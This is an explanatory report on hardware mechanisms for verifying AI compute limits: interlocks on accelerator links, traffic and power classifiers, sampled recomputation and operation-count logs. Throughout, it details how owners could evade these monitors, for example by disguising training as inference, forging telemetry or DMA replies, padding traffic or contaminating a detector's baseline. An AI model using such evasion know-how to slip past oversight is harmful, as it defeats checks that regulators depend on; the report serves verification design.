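The blind spot will probably grow. NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* mentions future NVLink groups of up to 1,152 accelerators. If each were ten times as fast as an H100, the group could reach 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at full speed. Real jobs run slower, but even at a third of full speed the run would take only five months. The accelerators would not need to exchange data through a NIC, so the NIC would no longer be a dependable place to catch a forbidden training run.

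One partial remedy is to seal the whole rack and treat it as a single large accelerator, with the NICs at its boundary. The inspectors could assume that the rack had used its full capacity, or ask the owner to account for that capacity. This works only if something also guards the front-end and management networks. The rules would then apply to whole racks, and nobody could tell from the traffic what each accelerator did.

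### Could a third party build a device for NVLink?

A better-placed guarantee processor would have to handle NVLink, which NVIDIA owns. NVIDIA began licensing it to other chip makers in May 2025, through a programme called NVLink Fusion. At the launch, customers could connect either their own CPU to NVIDIA's GPUs or their own accelerator to NVIDIA's CPU, according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025). The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* stressed that this did not open NVLink to everyone, and that customers could not use it to connect their own CPUs to their own accelerators.

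NVIDIA has since become more flexible, and now says that customers can take as much or as little of the platform as they want. In December 2025 it announced that Amazon would use NVLink with its Trainium4 accelerators, in a project that also includes Amazon's Graviton CPUs and Nitro system. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* points out that NVIDIA can now sell its switches into racks whose CPUs, accelerators and NICs all come from other companies.

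NVIDIA still requires every system to contain at least one of its products, such as a CPU, GPU or switch, and still decides who receives a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* (2026). NVIDIA may also keep to itself the software that starts and configures the links, according to a source at Alchip, a chip design company, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (2025). Alchip replied that it supports the programme, but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

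Prices are mostly secret. When the chip maker d-Matrix joined the NVLink Fusion alliance in September 2026, the companies did not disclose the financial terms (ServerNews, *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion*, 2026). But new partners keep arriving. *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* (de Looper, 2026) reports a November memorandum between Nvidia and two Korean companies.

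These arrangements mainly concern CPUs and accelerators, the chips at the ends of a link. A guarantee processor would sit in the middle, and none of the announced deals covers such a device. In NVIDIA's diagrams of the programme, customers can substitute their own CPU, accelerator or NIC, but the NVLink switch is always NVIDIA's. Marvell's 2026 deal includes compatible "scale-up networking", but it is unclear whether that includes switches. For now, an independent group wanting to put a guarantee processor on NVLink would need NVIDIA's consent and probably help from its engineers.

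The programme may still give companies that design their own accelerators a place to put an interlock. Their chips reach NVLink through a small NVIDIA chiplet, which is joined to the compute die over UCIe, a published standard for connecting chiplets. All of the accelerator's NVLink traffic crosses this connection. The designer could in principle put the interlock on its own side of the connection, where it would not have to handle NVLink's private format. This would not cover NVIDIA's own GPUs, and the interlock would have to be nearly as fast as NVLink itself.

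AMD, Broadcom and others support an open alternative called UALink. A published standard would make an independent relay easier to design, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that no production hardware used UALink yet.

### How long would it take?

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. The new chips would then have to displace the old ones. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Integrated hardware would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total from when the manufacturer begins serious work. The second estimate assumes that computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, old chips will stay useful for longer.

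A retrofit could be deployed without waiting for old chips to go out of use. Petrie and Aarne think one could be ready in 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to integrate with current hardware and workloads, which they call the main uncertainty. Otherwise deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the feature in. A retrofit could also be used on chips in countries that cannot buy the newest NVIDIA models. However, an attacker could separate it from the accelerator more easily than a built-in processor.

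They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI developers might keep using the same hardware and buildings for years afterwards. This was already ambitious when the study appeared in April 2025. A retrofit project started that month would have finished between April 2027 and April 2029, and integrated hardware could not have displaced older chips before the end of 2028.

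No public prototype sits in the data path as of December 2026, so deployment at scale in 2027 no longer looks achievable. By the same estimates, work begun today would produce an easy retrofit between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, and integrated hardware between mid-2030 and late 2034. An agreement that took effect before 2030 would mostly have to cover accelerators built without a guarantee processor. For those, the realistic options are new firmware, a replacement NIC or a device that only takes readings, though each gives weaker evidence than an interlock built into the package.

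## What can the processor see, and what stays hidden inside the chip package?

An accelerator's links carry its code, its inputs and any results it shares with other accelerators. A guarantee processor that read all of them could reconstruct much of a large training run. It could reconstruct far less of a job that fits on one chip, because the calculation stays inside the package. If the owner or the chip maker encrypts the links, a processor without the keys can still measure the size, timing and destination of each message.

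### What crosses each link

Activations, in this table, are the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next.

| Link | Contents, if the processor can read them | What timing and volume suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Host link | Kernel code, launch commands, training text or users' prompts, results, and the weights when a job loads or saves them | When a job starts, how often it launches work and how fast it takes in data |
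| Scale-up links | Partial results within a layer, and some activations and gradients | Which accelerators share a layer, and how quickly they get through the layers |
| Scale-out network, at the NIC | Activations passed between blocks of layers, and gradients from copies of the model | How many accelerators work on one job, and how long a training step takes |

For a single accelerator, the host link reveals the most because it carries the code. Training needs kernels that calculate gradients and update the weights, which ordinary inference does not need. But calculating gradients also uses matrix multiplications, so an owner could write training code that resembles other work. Launch commands can also reveal little, because software can record a long sequence of kernels once and replay it with a single command. The processor would then have to remember what each recorded sequence contains.

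### How a divided model looks from outside

Developers can divide a large model among accelerators in several ways, and each way produces its own pattern of traffic. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the training of one of Huawei's models, a mixture of experts in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

| Method | What each accelerator holds | Pattern of traffic | Size of one transfer | Share of traffic |
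|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | The group adds its partial results together | 360 MB | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | A part of each long text | Each member collects the others' results | 180 or 360 MB | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Every member sends to every other | 10.5 MB | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or its share of one | The copies add up their gradients | 712 MB | 1.3% |
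| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Each member sends to its neighbour | 192 MB | 0.1% |

Under tensor parallelism, the next layer cannot start until the group has added its results, so a few accelerators exchange large messages almost continuously. Liao and colleagues counted 4,992 such transfers, compared with 64 for data parallelism. In data parallelism, copies of the model work independently and then exchange gradients in a large burst. Pipeline parallelism sends a few equal-sized messages between fixed pairs of accelerators. Expert parallelism sends messages in all directions, and their destinations depend on the text.

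Tensor parallelism usually stays within 8 to 64 neighbouring accelerators. If one rack contained all the tensor and sequence traffic, its NICs would carry only about 3% of the total. The split differs for other models. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of network congestion, also describes expert traffic as comparable to data-parallel traffic, and pipeline traffic as small.

The remaining 3% can still reveal a lot because training traffic is regular. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), the model's design and how developers divide it determine which accelerators communicate, how much they send and in what order. The backward calculation starts at the last layers, so the accelerators that hold those layers exchange gradients first. An observer could use this order to guess which part of the model each accelerator holds.

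*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers keep their configurations private. It uses records from network switches that list each flow's start time, duration, size, source and destination, but not its contents. It works in four steps.

1. It groups accelerators that exchange data, since those in different jobs do not communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.
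2. It looks for long gaps in the traffic between each pair of accelerators, which mark the boundaries between training steps.
3. If a pair's flows within a step are all the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline-parallel. If the sizes vary, it labels the pair as data-parallel.
4. It corrects mistakes by consistency. If A and B hold matching parts of two copies of the model, and so do B and C, then A and C must do so too.

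With one minute of records from five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the system labelled every pair correctly, compared with 96% without the correction step. It also reconstructed the timing of a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3%, and identified 19 separate jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs.

A guarantee processor in the NIC could collect similar records, even from encrypted traffic. The records would show how many accelerators a job used and for how long, which puts an upper limit on its computation. Jiang and colleagues studied a platform built for training, so they did not test whether the method can tell training from inference. The platform's customers also had no reason to disguise their traffic. The result should worry developers too, because the switch records revealed configurations that the customers had kept private.

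### What never leaves the package

No device on the links can access the traffic between the compute dies and the HBM, the largest flow of data in an AI server. Registers and caches, the small fast memories on the dies, are even less accessible. What a device on the links can access depends on the hardware. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerator workloads, Wang, Huang and colleagues distinguish GPUs with their own memory, such as NVIDIA's and AMD's, from those that share the CPU's memory. Even a Rubin GPU, which has its own memory, can also use its CPU's memory, and that traffic crosses the host link.

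A processor on the links cannot measure how often the accelerator uses a piece of data, because text that crosses the host link once can stay in HBM for many rounds of training. Gradients that an accelerator calculates only for its own weights may never cross a link.

The processor also cannot directly observe which operations the dies execute. It can record the code and the launch command, but these are evidence of the work done only if the accelerator runs the code as written. Petrie and Aarne apply that condition to any analysis of kernels. Even when the accelerator runs the code as written, the amount of work may depend on the data, for example when a kernel repeats a loop until it reaches a certain result. The processor could test some of this by recomputing random samples if it has the inputs.

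A job on a single accelerator leaves the least evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained models with up to 21 billion weights on one NVIDIA H200, which has about half the HBM of a Rubin GPU. Such a job needs no scale-up traffic. Code and text go in over the host link, but nothing substantial has to come out until the owner saves the weights.

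### Why counters and memory reads need a trustworthy accelerator

Accelerators contain performance counters, circuits that count events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. These counters could supply much of the information missing from the links. But the accelerator itself produces the readings, and the owner controls the driver that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an owner could invent readings, or replay those from an authorised job while running a hidden one.

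*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings from NVIDIA's management software. An interlock on the host link could measure two of them directly, the rates of PCIe traffic in each direction. An external sensor could check the power reading and perhaps the temperature. An inspector would have to rely on the accelerator's own reports for the other five, which are GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, the amount of memory in use and two clock speeds. Rahman and Tajdari state that their method needs hardware that stops the owner from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. They compared the reported power with a smart plug's measurements for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, but that test involved no tampering.

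More detailed counters are also slow to read. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that identifies kinds of inference from 24 counters per kernel, but the tool it uses to read them makes the workload take 13 to 54 times as long.

DMA has a similar weakness. An owner could forge the reply on its way to the guarantee processor, or a dishonest GPU could return false data. A signature would protect the reply in transit but would not show that the GPU had read the right memory.

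Copying all 80 GB of an H100's memory would also take at least 1.25 seconds, because its PCIe link carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. A training job would keep changing the memory during that time unless the processor paused the job. Small random samples would be quicker to copy, but the accelerator would still supply them.

### Does confidential computing still block memory reads?

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found that NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked DMA by other companies' devices. They suggested that NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

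NVIDIA does not appear to have announced such a change as of December 2026. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) still lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets other devices access GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential computing. GPUDirect RDMA is also absent from the notes' separate list of features that NVIDIA might enable later. NVIDIA's more recent article, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, describes confidential computing across eight Blackwell GPUs without mentioning DMA by third-party devices. Confidential mode also blocks NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools with firewalls, according to an operations guide from the company.

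Encryption is spreading to more of the links. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to protect the host link. In the older one, the CPU puts encrypted data in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. The newer one encrypts the PCIe link itself and admits a device to the protected environment once the two sides have established trust. A guarantee processor might be able to join in the same way, but NVIDIA would have to let it read the GPU's memory.

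NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode left NVLink unencrypted in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the Blackwell version encrypts it. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, confidential computing covers the whole system in the Vera Rubin rack and encrypts data in transit on every bus.

This encryption is good for customers, but without the keys, a relay between two NVIDIA chips could measure the timing and volume of traffic but could not read code, partial results or gradients. An interlock inside the accelerator could avoid the problem by reading data before it is encrypted. A developer could also turn confidential computing off, but that would expose its model to the server's operator. An agreement that relied on a separate device would therefore have to settle who holds the keys.

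### How much can one rack compute in a month?

A rack with no processor on its internal links is a much larger blind spot than a single accelerator. As a rough example, take a rack of 72 accelerators, each with a top speed of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, Petrie and Aarne's figure for an H100. Assume that they average 40% of that speed for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds.

72 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 operations

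Newer chips are much faster, especially at low precision. A rack of accelerators twenty times as fast would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in the same month without using the scale-out network.

From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The faster rack would do about 3% of that in a month, so a developer would need about 34 of them to reach the threshold in 30 days. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One of the faster racks could reach that in about three and a half months.

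Thresholds of this size are meant for training a new model from scratch, and changing an existing one takes much less computation. For each token, the forward calculation takes about two operations per weight and the backward calculation about four, so training takes about six. For a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, that is 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token. The faster rack could train such a model on about 1.2 trillion more tokens in a month. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has enough HBM for about 51 bytes per weight, several times what training usually needs. An owner could therefore retrain a model inside one rack to remove its safeguards, and the NICs might carry only the finished weights.

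### Telling training from inference

If the contents of the links are unreadable, or the work never reaches them, an inspector could try to classify the work from indirect signs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that large-scale training might be recognisable by its number of accelerators, steady high utilisation and communication patterns. Traffic between groups of accelerators may also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inference may need to send only tokens between groups, while other ways of dividing the work send far larger activations or gradients. However, most experiments so far have used power and the accelerator's own readings.

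Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, taking readings once a second. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises and retrained the classifier. On families of disguise it had not seen, its accuracy averaged 92.2%, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones.

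Power has the advantage that an inspector can measure it without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of a step, which draws less power than the calculations before it because memory speed limits it.

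Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference. When trained on examples of the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. In the fourth, the owner mixes a lot of genuine inference with brief low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. The classifier caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

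Both classifiers learn from examples of training, whereas the detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. When it ran continuously, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

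The detector's weakness is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the owner's hardware. The detector sets its alarm threshold from 340 windows of that recording. After 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) were added to the recording, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms. Inspectors could check the detector by running some known training, but it would still have recognised ordinary training and passed.

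*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power use of a whole building. During training, many accelerators calculate together and then exchange gradients, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. The method tracks this cycle as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. However, the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar cycle would also be flagged as training.

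These studies suggest that hiding training from a good sensor is difficult, but their experiments were far smaller than a data centre. Both experiments with current sensors used a single GPU, and the detector trained on permitted work was tested with a small model of 168 million weights. One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be tolerable for one GPU, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would need to combine evidence from many accelerators before acting.

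Ansari warns that classification depends on training and inference having distinct signatures, which they could lose as their designs converge. Even a perfect classifier would not reveal what a model was learning.

### Encryption, compression and padding

An owner can make indirect evidence less useful by changing how data crosses the links. Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually not their size, timing or destination. Jiang and colleagues' method would therefore still work on encrypted traffic, as long as the switches could read the addresses. But encryption prevents checks that need the actual numbers, such as recomputing a partial result. An owner could write kernels that encrypt data inside the accelerator before sending it. The kernels' code would have to cross the host link first, so a processor that could read the code might block it from running.

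Compression reduces traffic and can make message sizes depend on the data. A classifier that expects gradients of a certain size might then misclassify a large training run as a smaller one, or as something else. Developers also compress gradients simply to save bandwidth, so compression alone would not be suspicious.

Padding adds dummy data, delays or unnecessary work to cover up a pattern. At the extreme, an owner could keep every link equally busy at all times, so that volume and timing revealed almost nothing about the job. The dummy traffic would compete with real traffic for bandwidth, and delays would leave accelerators idle. Hiding the rhythm of training from a power meter can be inefficient too. The most effective method Kimpson and colleagues found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still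 detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

Padding would count against the owner if inspectors treated all unexplained accelerator time as training at full speed, as they might for a sealed rack.

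## How could it check claims about a workload from the traffic it sees?

Classifiers have to infer what an accelerator is doing. The task is easier if the developer describes the work in detail, because the guarantee processor then only has to test whether the description is true.

### Snapshots for a later audit

An early version of this idea relied on inspectors. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed firmware that saves a hash of the weights in an accelerator's memory at random moments, so that the owner can't predict them and swap in harmless weights just before. The owner keeps the weights and a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. When inspectors ask about a hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. Re-running parts of the transcript shows whether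 that training would have produced those weights. Shavit considers it plausible, though unproven, that nobody could invent a different transcript that ends at exactly the same weights.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, each of which saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Over one month, the owner spends 9.9 × 10^24 operations training a model that has already passed the agreed limit. A randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8% chance of having been used in that training, and a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot that month. Inspectors would therefore find evidence on about 3.6% of the chips they examine, and around 63 inspections a month would give them a 90% chance of catching the owner. Smaller runs are much harder to catch, and Shavit's method needs about 24,000 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3's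 training.

Someone also has to re-run the transcripts. Zero-knowledge proofs reveal only that a statement is true, but according to Ansari, Shavit found them too inefficient at this scale and suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such a cluster would need access to the developer's code, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. A guarantee processor could avoid this by doing the checks where the data already is.

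### Declaring the compute graph

Petrie and Aarne would have the developer declare a compute graph, a list of every operation and data transfer in order. One entry might be "multiply block A by block B and write the result to block C". The list could be fairly simple because accelerators mostly perform a small set of operations on large blocks of numbers. Tools such as PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, already produce similar graphs internally.

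A developer can make a static declaration, which describes the whole job before it starts. The guarantee processor can then check the declaration against the rules in advance and later confirm that the accelerators followed it. This suits a job whose steps never depend on the data, such as running a fixed number of steps of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

A static plan does not suit a sparse mixture-of-experts model, where a small network called a router picks each token's experts layer by layer. Nobody knows which experts will be busy, or which accelerators will exchange data, until the layer runs. The developer therefore has to make a dynamic declaration, reporting each operation as it happens. This also avoids the problem that no algorithm can work out in advance what every possible program will do, because a log of completed operations has no undecided branches.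 But the processor may detect a violation only after some of the forbidden work is done. Stopping the work earlier requires a static plan or a check on the code before it runs.

Once the processor has a reliable graph, some rules are easy to test, such as a limit on operations or on the number of linked accelerators. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be harder to tell whether a job involves reinforcement learning, or whether a developer ran a safety test properly. They call dynamic logging with automatic checks the most significant breakthrough their project could make. They estimate that the description language and the checks on individual operations would take about 20 person-years.

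*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a much simpler declaration, in which the operator states whether a job is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and user data. The system certifies a log of that data, and inspectors test it later. This scheme requires less of the hardware, but it again needs a trusted place for the tests.

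### Recomputing a random sample

A declaration may be false, because it comes from a CPU or accelerator that the owner controls. The interlock can check transfers directly, since it handles the messages. It can't observe the arithmetic, so unless the accelerator can be trusted to follow its code, the interlock has to repeat some of the arithmetic and compare the results.

Petrie and Aarne's target of 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's work corresponds to one of its 192 streaming multiprocessors, identical blocks that share the arithmetic between them. If the guarantee processor checks each false operation independently with probability 1/192, the probability of catching at least one of k false operations is

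P = 1 − (1 − 1/192)^k

This is about 63% for 192 false operations and 99% for 882. Other checking rates give the following results.

| Share of operations checked | Chance of catching 100 false operations | False operations needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 1 in 192 | 41% | 882 |
| 1 in 19,200 | 0.5% | About 88,400 |

Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second, so 882 false kernels would be 88 seconds of work on one accelerator. A large forbidden run would use thousands of accelerators, and inspectors need to catch only one false kernel on any of them. If 10,000 accelerators falsified all their work, checking even 1 in 19,200 kernels would almost certainly expose them within a second. The 1/192 target therefore looks higher than necessary for large runs, though it would help with short jobs on a few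 chips. This matters because 1/192 of even an H100's speed is about 10^13 operations per second, which is a lot for a small chip that outsiders can audit. Petrie and Aarne accept that a lower rate might work.

The chance of catching misreporting depends more on the number of checks than on the size of the record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it, however many records there are. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning and inference, gives a similar example. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work, checking ten blocks catches it about 65% of the time.

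Recomputing a small part of every operation is also better than recomputing all of a few. To recompute one entry in the product of two matrices, the processor needs only one row of the first and one column of the second. If the accelerator never did the multiplication and returned made-up numbers, checking almost any entry would reveal it. An owner could avoid detection by falsifying only a few entries, but would still have to do most of the declared work.

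These probabilities assume that the owner cannot predict which operations the processor will check, and commits to each result before finding out. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, chooses the intervals to check only after the provider has finished and published commitments it cannot change. A guarantee processor could choose operations with a random number generator inside the enclosure.

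The processor must also receive the real inputs and outputs. An owner who forged the replies to the processor's DMA reads could supply two fake matrices with their correct product, and pass the check while the accelerator did something else. To make this harder, the processor can require the output of each operation to match the input of the next. The forged data would then have to be consistent from what entered through the interlock to the results that left through it, and producing such data is close to doing the declared work. But if a job sends out few results, the processor has little to compare. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a chiplet under the HBM that would read the memory traffic directly, so it would not need to trust the accelerator's replies.

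Recomputation tests only the work that the owner has declared, so an owner could describe one job truthfully and run another in the remaining time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) tries to set an upper limit on hidden work using a power trace, but it has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm this. Recomputation could provide that confirmation, and inspectors could then estimate how much more the accelerators could have done with the remaining time and power. The estimate would be uncertain because the owner also controls the clock speeds and number formats, which affect how much energy each operation takes.

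### Rounding errors and recent tests

Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation even when nobody is cheating, because they add numbers in a different order and round at different points. The processor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest owner can hide small changes within that tolerance.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) addresses this problem in a different setting. It aims to prove that a company trained a model with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no person's data has much influence on the result. A protected area of the server's CPU holds the model and adds the noise, while an untrusted GPU calculates the gradients. After the GPU submits each gradient, the CPU secretly chooses whether to recompute it. If the submitted and recomputed gradients differ slightly, the CPU adds the difference to a running total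 and stops the training when the total passes a limit. If they differ a lot, the CPU repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding what to do. An owner can therefore make some small changes but cannot keep making them for the whole run.

In the main configuration, the CPU checks a tenth of the steps. If 50 steps were clearly forged, it would catch at least one with 99.5% probability. The system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on language tasks, while training entirely on the CPU took eight to nine times as long. However, the models were small, such as GPT-2, and Ge and colleagues had to calibrate the tolerance for each combination of GPU and CPU software. A guarantee processor would need similar calibration for each type of accelerator.

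Another option is to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same. A guarantee processor would be different hardware, so it would have to reproduce the accelerator's rounding exactly. Researchers have done this for individual arithmetic units but not yet for a whole inference system.

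Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested random replay on larger models, with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimizer's state at every update, and the state after one update must match the state before the next. It then replays about 1% of the updates. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and training took at most 19% longer. This is the best evidence so far that sampling can add little training time, but a guarantee processor could not rely on the same assumptions. The replays run on the same accelerator, and the method is secure only if the trainer cannot forge or alter some deliberately obscured software. A guarantee processor could replace that software with protected hardware, but it would still need an independent way to repeat the calculations.

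### Counting operations across accelerators

To enforce a limit on a training run, the processors must add up the operations from every accelerator that contributed. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which each interlock keeps a log with one entry per source.

1. Each accelerator is off long enough at the start to lose any data in its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID, a random label for this period of use, and sets the count for that ID to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
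3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock sends its whole log first, as a prefix.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources it does not have. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Three accelerators are enough to show why the log needs separate entries. Suppose A's result reaches C both directly and through B.

| Event | With a single total | With one entry per source |
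|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B and C | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations on it | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| C performs 500 operations on it | C has 2,500 | C has A: 2,000 and C: 500 |
| B sends its result to C | C has 5,500 | C has A: 2,000, B: 1,000 and C: 500, or 3,500 in all |

The single total counts A's 2,000 operations twice. This error would recur each time two accelerators exchanged data, so the total would soon be meaningless in a long training run. Keeping the higher count works because each accelerator's count can only rise. If A later reports 2,600, C replaces the 2,000 with 2,600 instead of adding the two.

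The accelerator may keep working while it sends a long message, so operations done after the log was sent could affect the end of the message. To account for these operations, the interlock adds an allowance to its own count in advance and stops the message if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the message is finished.

The result is the amount of work that *could* have influenced the data, so it may be too high. If an accelerator switches to an unrelated job without restarting, the new job inherits the old count. The method can also miss work if a model generates many attempts at a problem and passes on only the best one, because operations on an accelerator whose attempts all failed would never enter the count. The log also needs a reliable count for each accelerator, which could come from performance counters, kernel code or power use. If only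 the NICs have interlocks, each sealed rack could be treated as one source running at full speed.

### Computation hidden in outside data

Training data, users' prompts and saved weights all come from outside the cluster, and any of them could contain the results of earlier computation. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save the weights on an ordinary disk and load them into a new job whose count starts at zero. A signed log saved with the weights could let an honest developer continue the old count, but the processor would still have no count for data that arrives without a log.

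A guarantee processor could record a hash of all the data that enters. An auditor would examine the data separately, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources, and sign the same hash to confirm that people wrote the data. But developers also train on text written by models. Auditors would need to know how much computation went into that text, and the parties would have to agree on whether that computation counts.

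The other answer is for the interlock to delay data, accepting it only if an auditor or a public blockchain shows that its hash is at least, say, three months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs need only nine restarts, or 27 months of waiting, but that is still a long delay. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting one run into several that secretly work in parallel, because those runs would have to exchange results constantly.

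A three-month delay would be acceptable for a fixed collection of books, but unworkable for answering users or training a model on live websites. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data immediately and keep a running total. The right allowance would be hard to set, because a fairly small file of changes to a model's weights can carry the benefit of a lot of computation. Petrie and colleagues describe smuggling through training data as an open but probably solvable problem.

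### Are the logs small enough?

Each entry in the operation log needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so entries for a million sources take about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. Sending the log takes about 33 microseconds at 900 GB/s, the speed of an H100's NVLink counting both directions, and about 300 microseconds at 100 GB/s, the speed of a fast NIC.

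Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the message that follows. In the Huawei model described earlier, the log would add about 4% to a 712 MB gradient exchange and 8% to a 360 MB tensor-parallel transfer, but it would nearly quadruple a 10.5 MB expert-parallel transfer. The receiving processor would also have to compare up to a million entries each time.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that some interlocks could summarise groups of accelerators. Designers could also extend the allowance for long messages, so that each interlock sent its full log once a second with enough allowance for the next second. Small messages could then travel without a log, as long as data from new sources waited for the next log. A hundred thousand accelerators at an H100's speed perform about 2 × 10^20 operations in a second, only 0.0002% of a 10^26 limit. The size of the operation log therefore seems manageable.

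The compute graph is harder to check because describing it takes so much data. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that each accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe. One accelerator would then produce 10 KB/s, and 100,000 would produce 1 GB/s. A million would produce 10 GB/s, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could keep the whole graph, so each processor would have to summarise its own part.

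The estimate of ten kernels a second is probably far too low. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure of about 30 milliseconds for one decoding step, which produces the next token. That gives 33 steps a second, and each step runs through every layer of the model. A model with 100 layers and ten kernels per layer would run 33,000 kernels a second. The description would grow by 33 MB/s on each accelerator and reach about 260 TB in 90 days, compared with 78 GB at ten kernels a second. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to store months of logs locally, which would be impractical at that rate. Measuring kernel launch rates on real training and inference clusters would show how serious the problem is.

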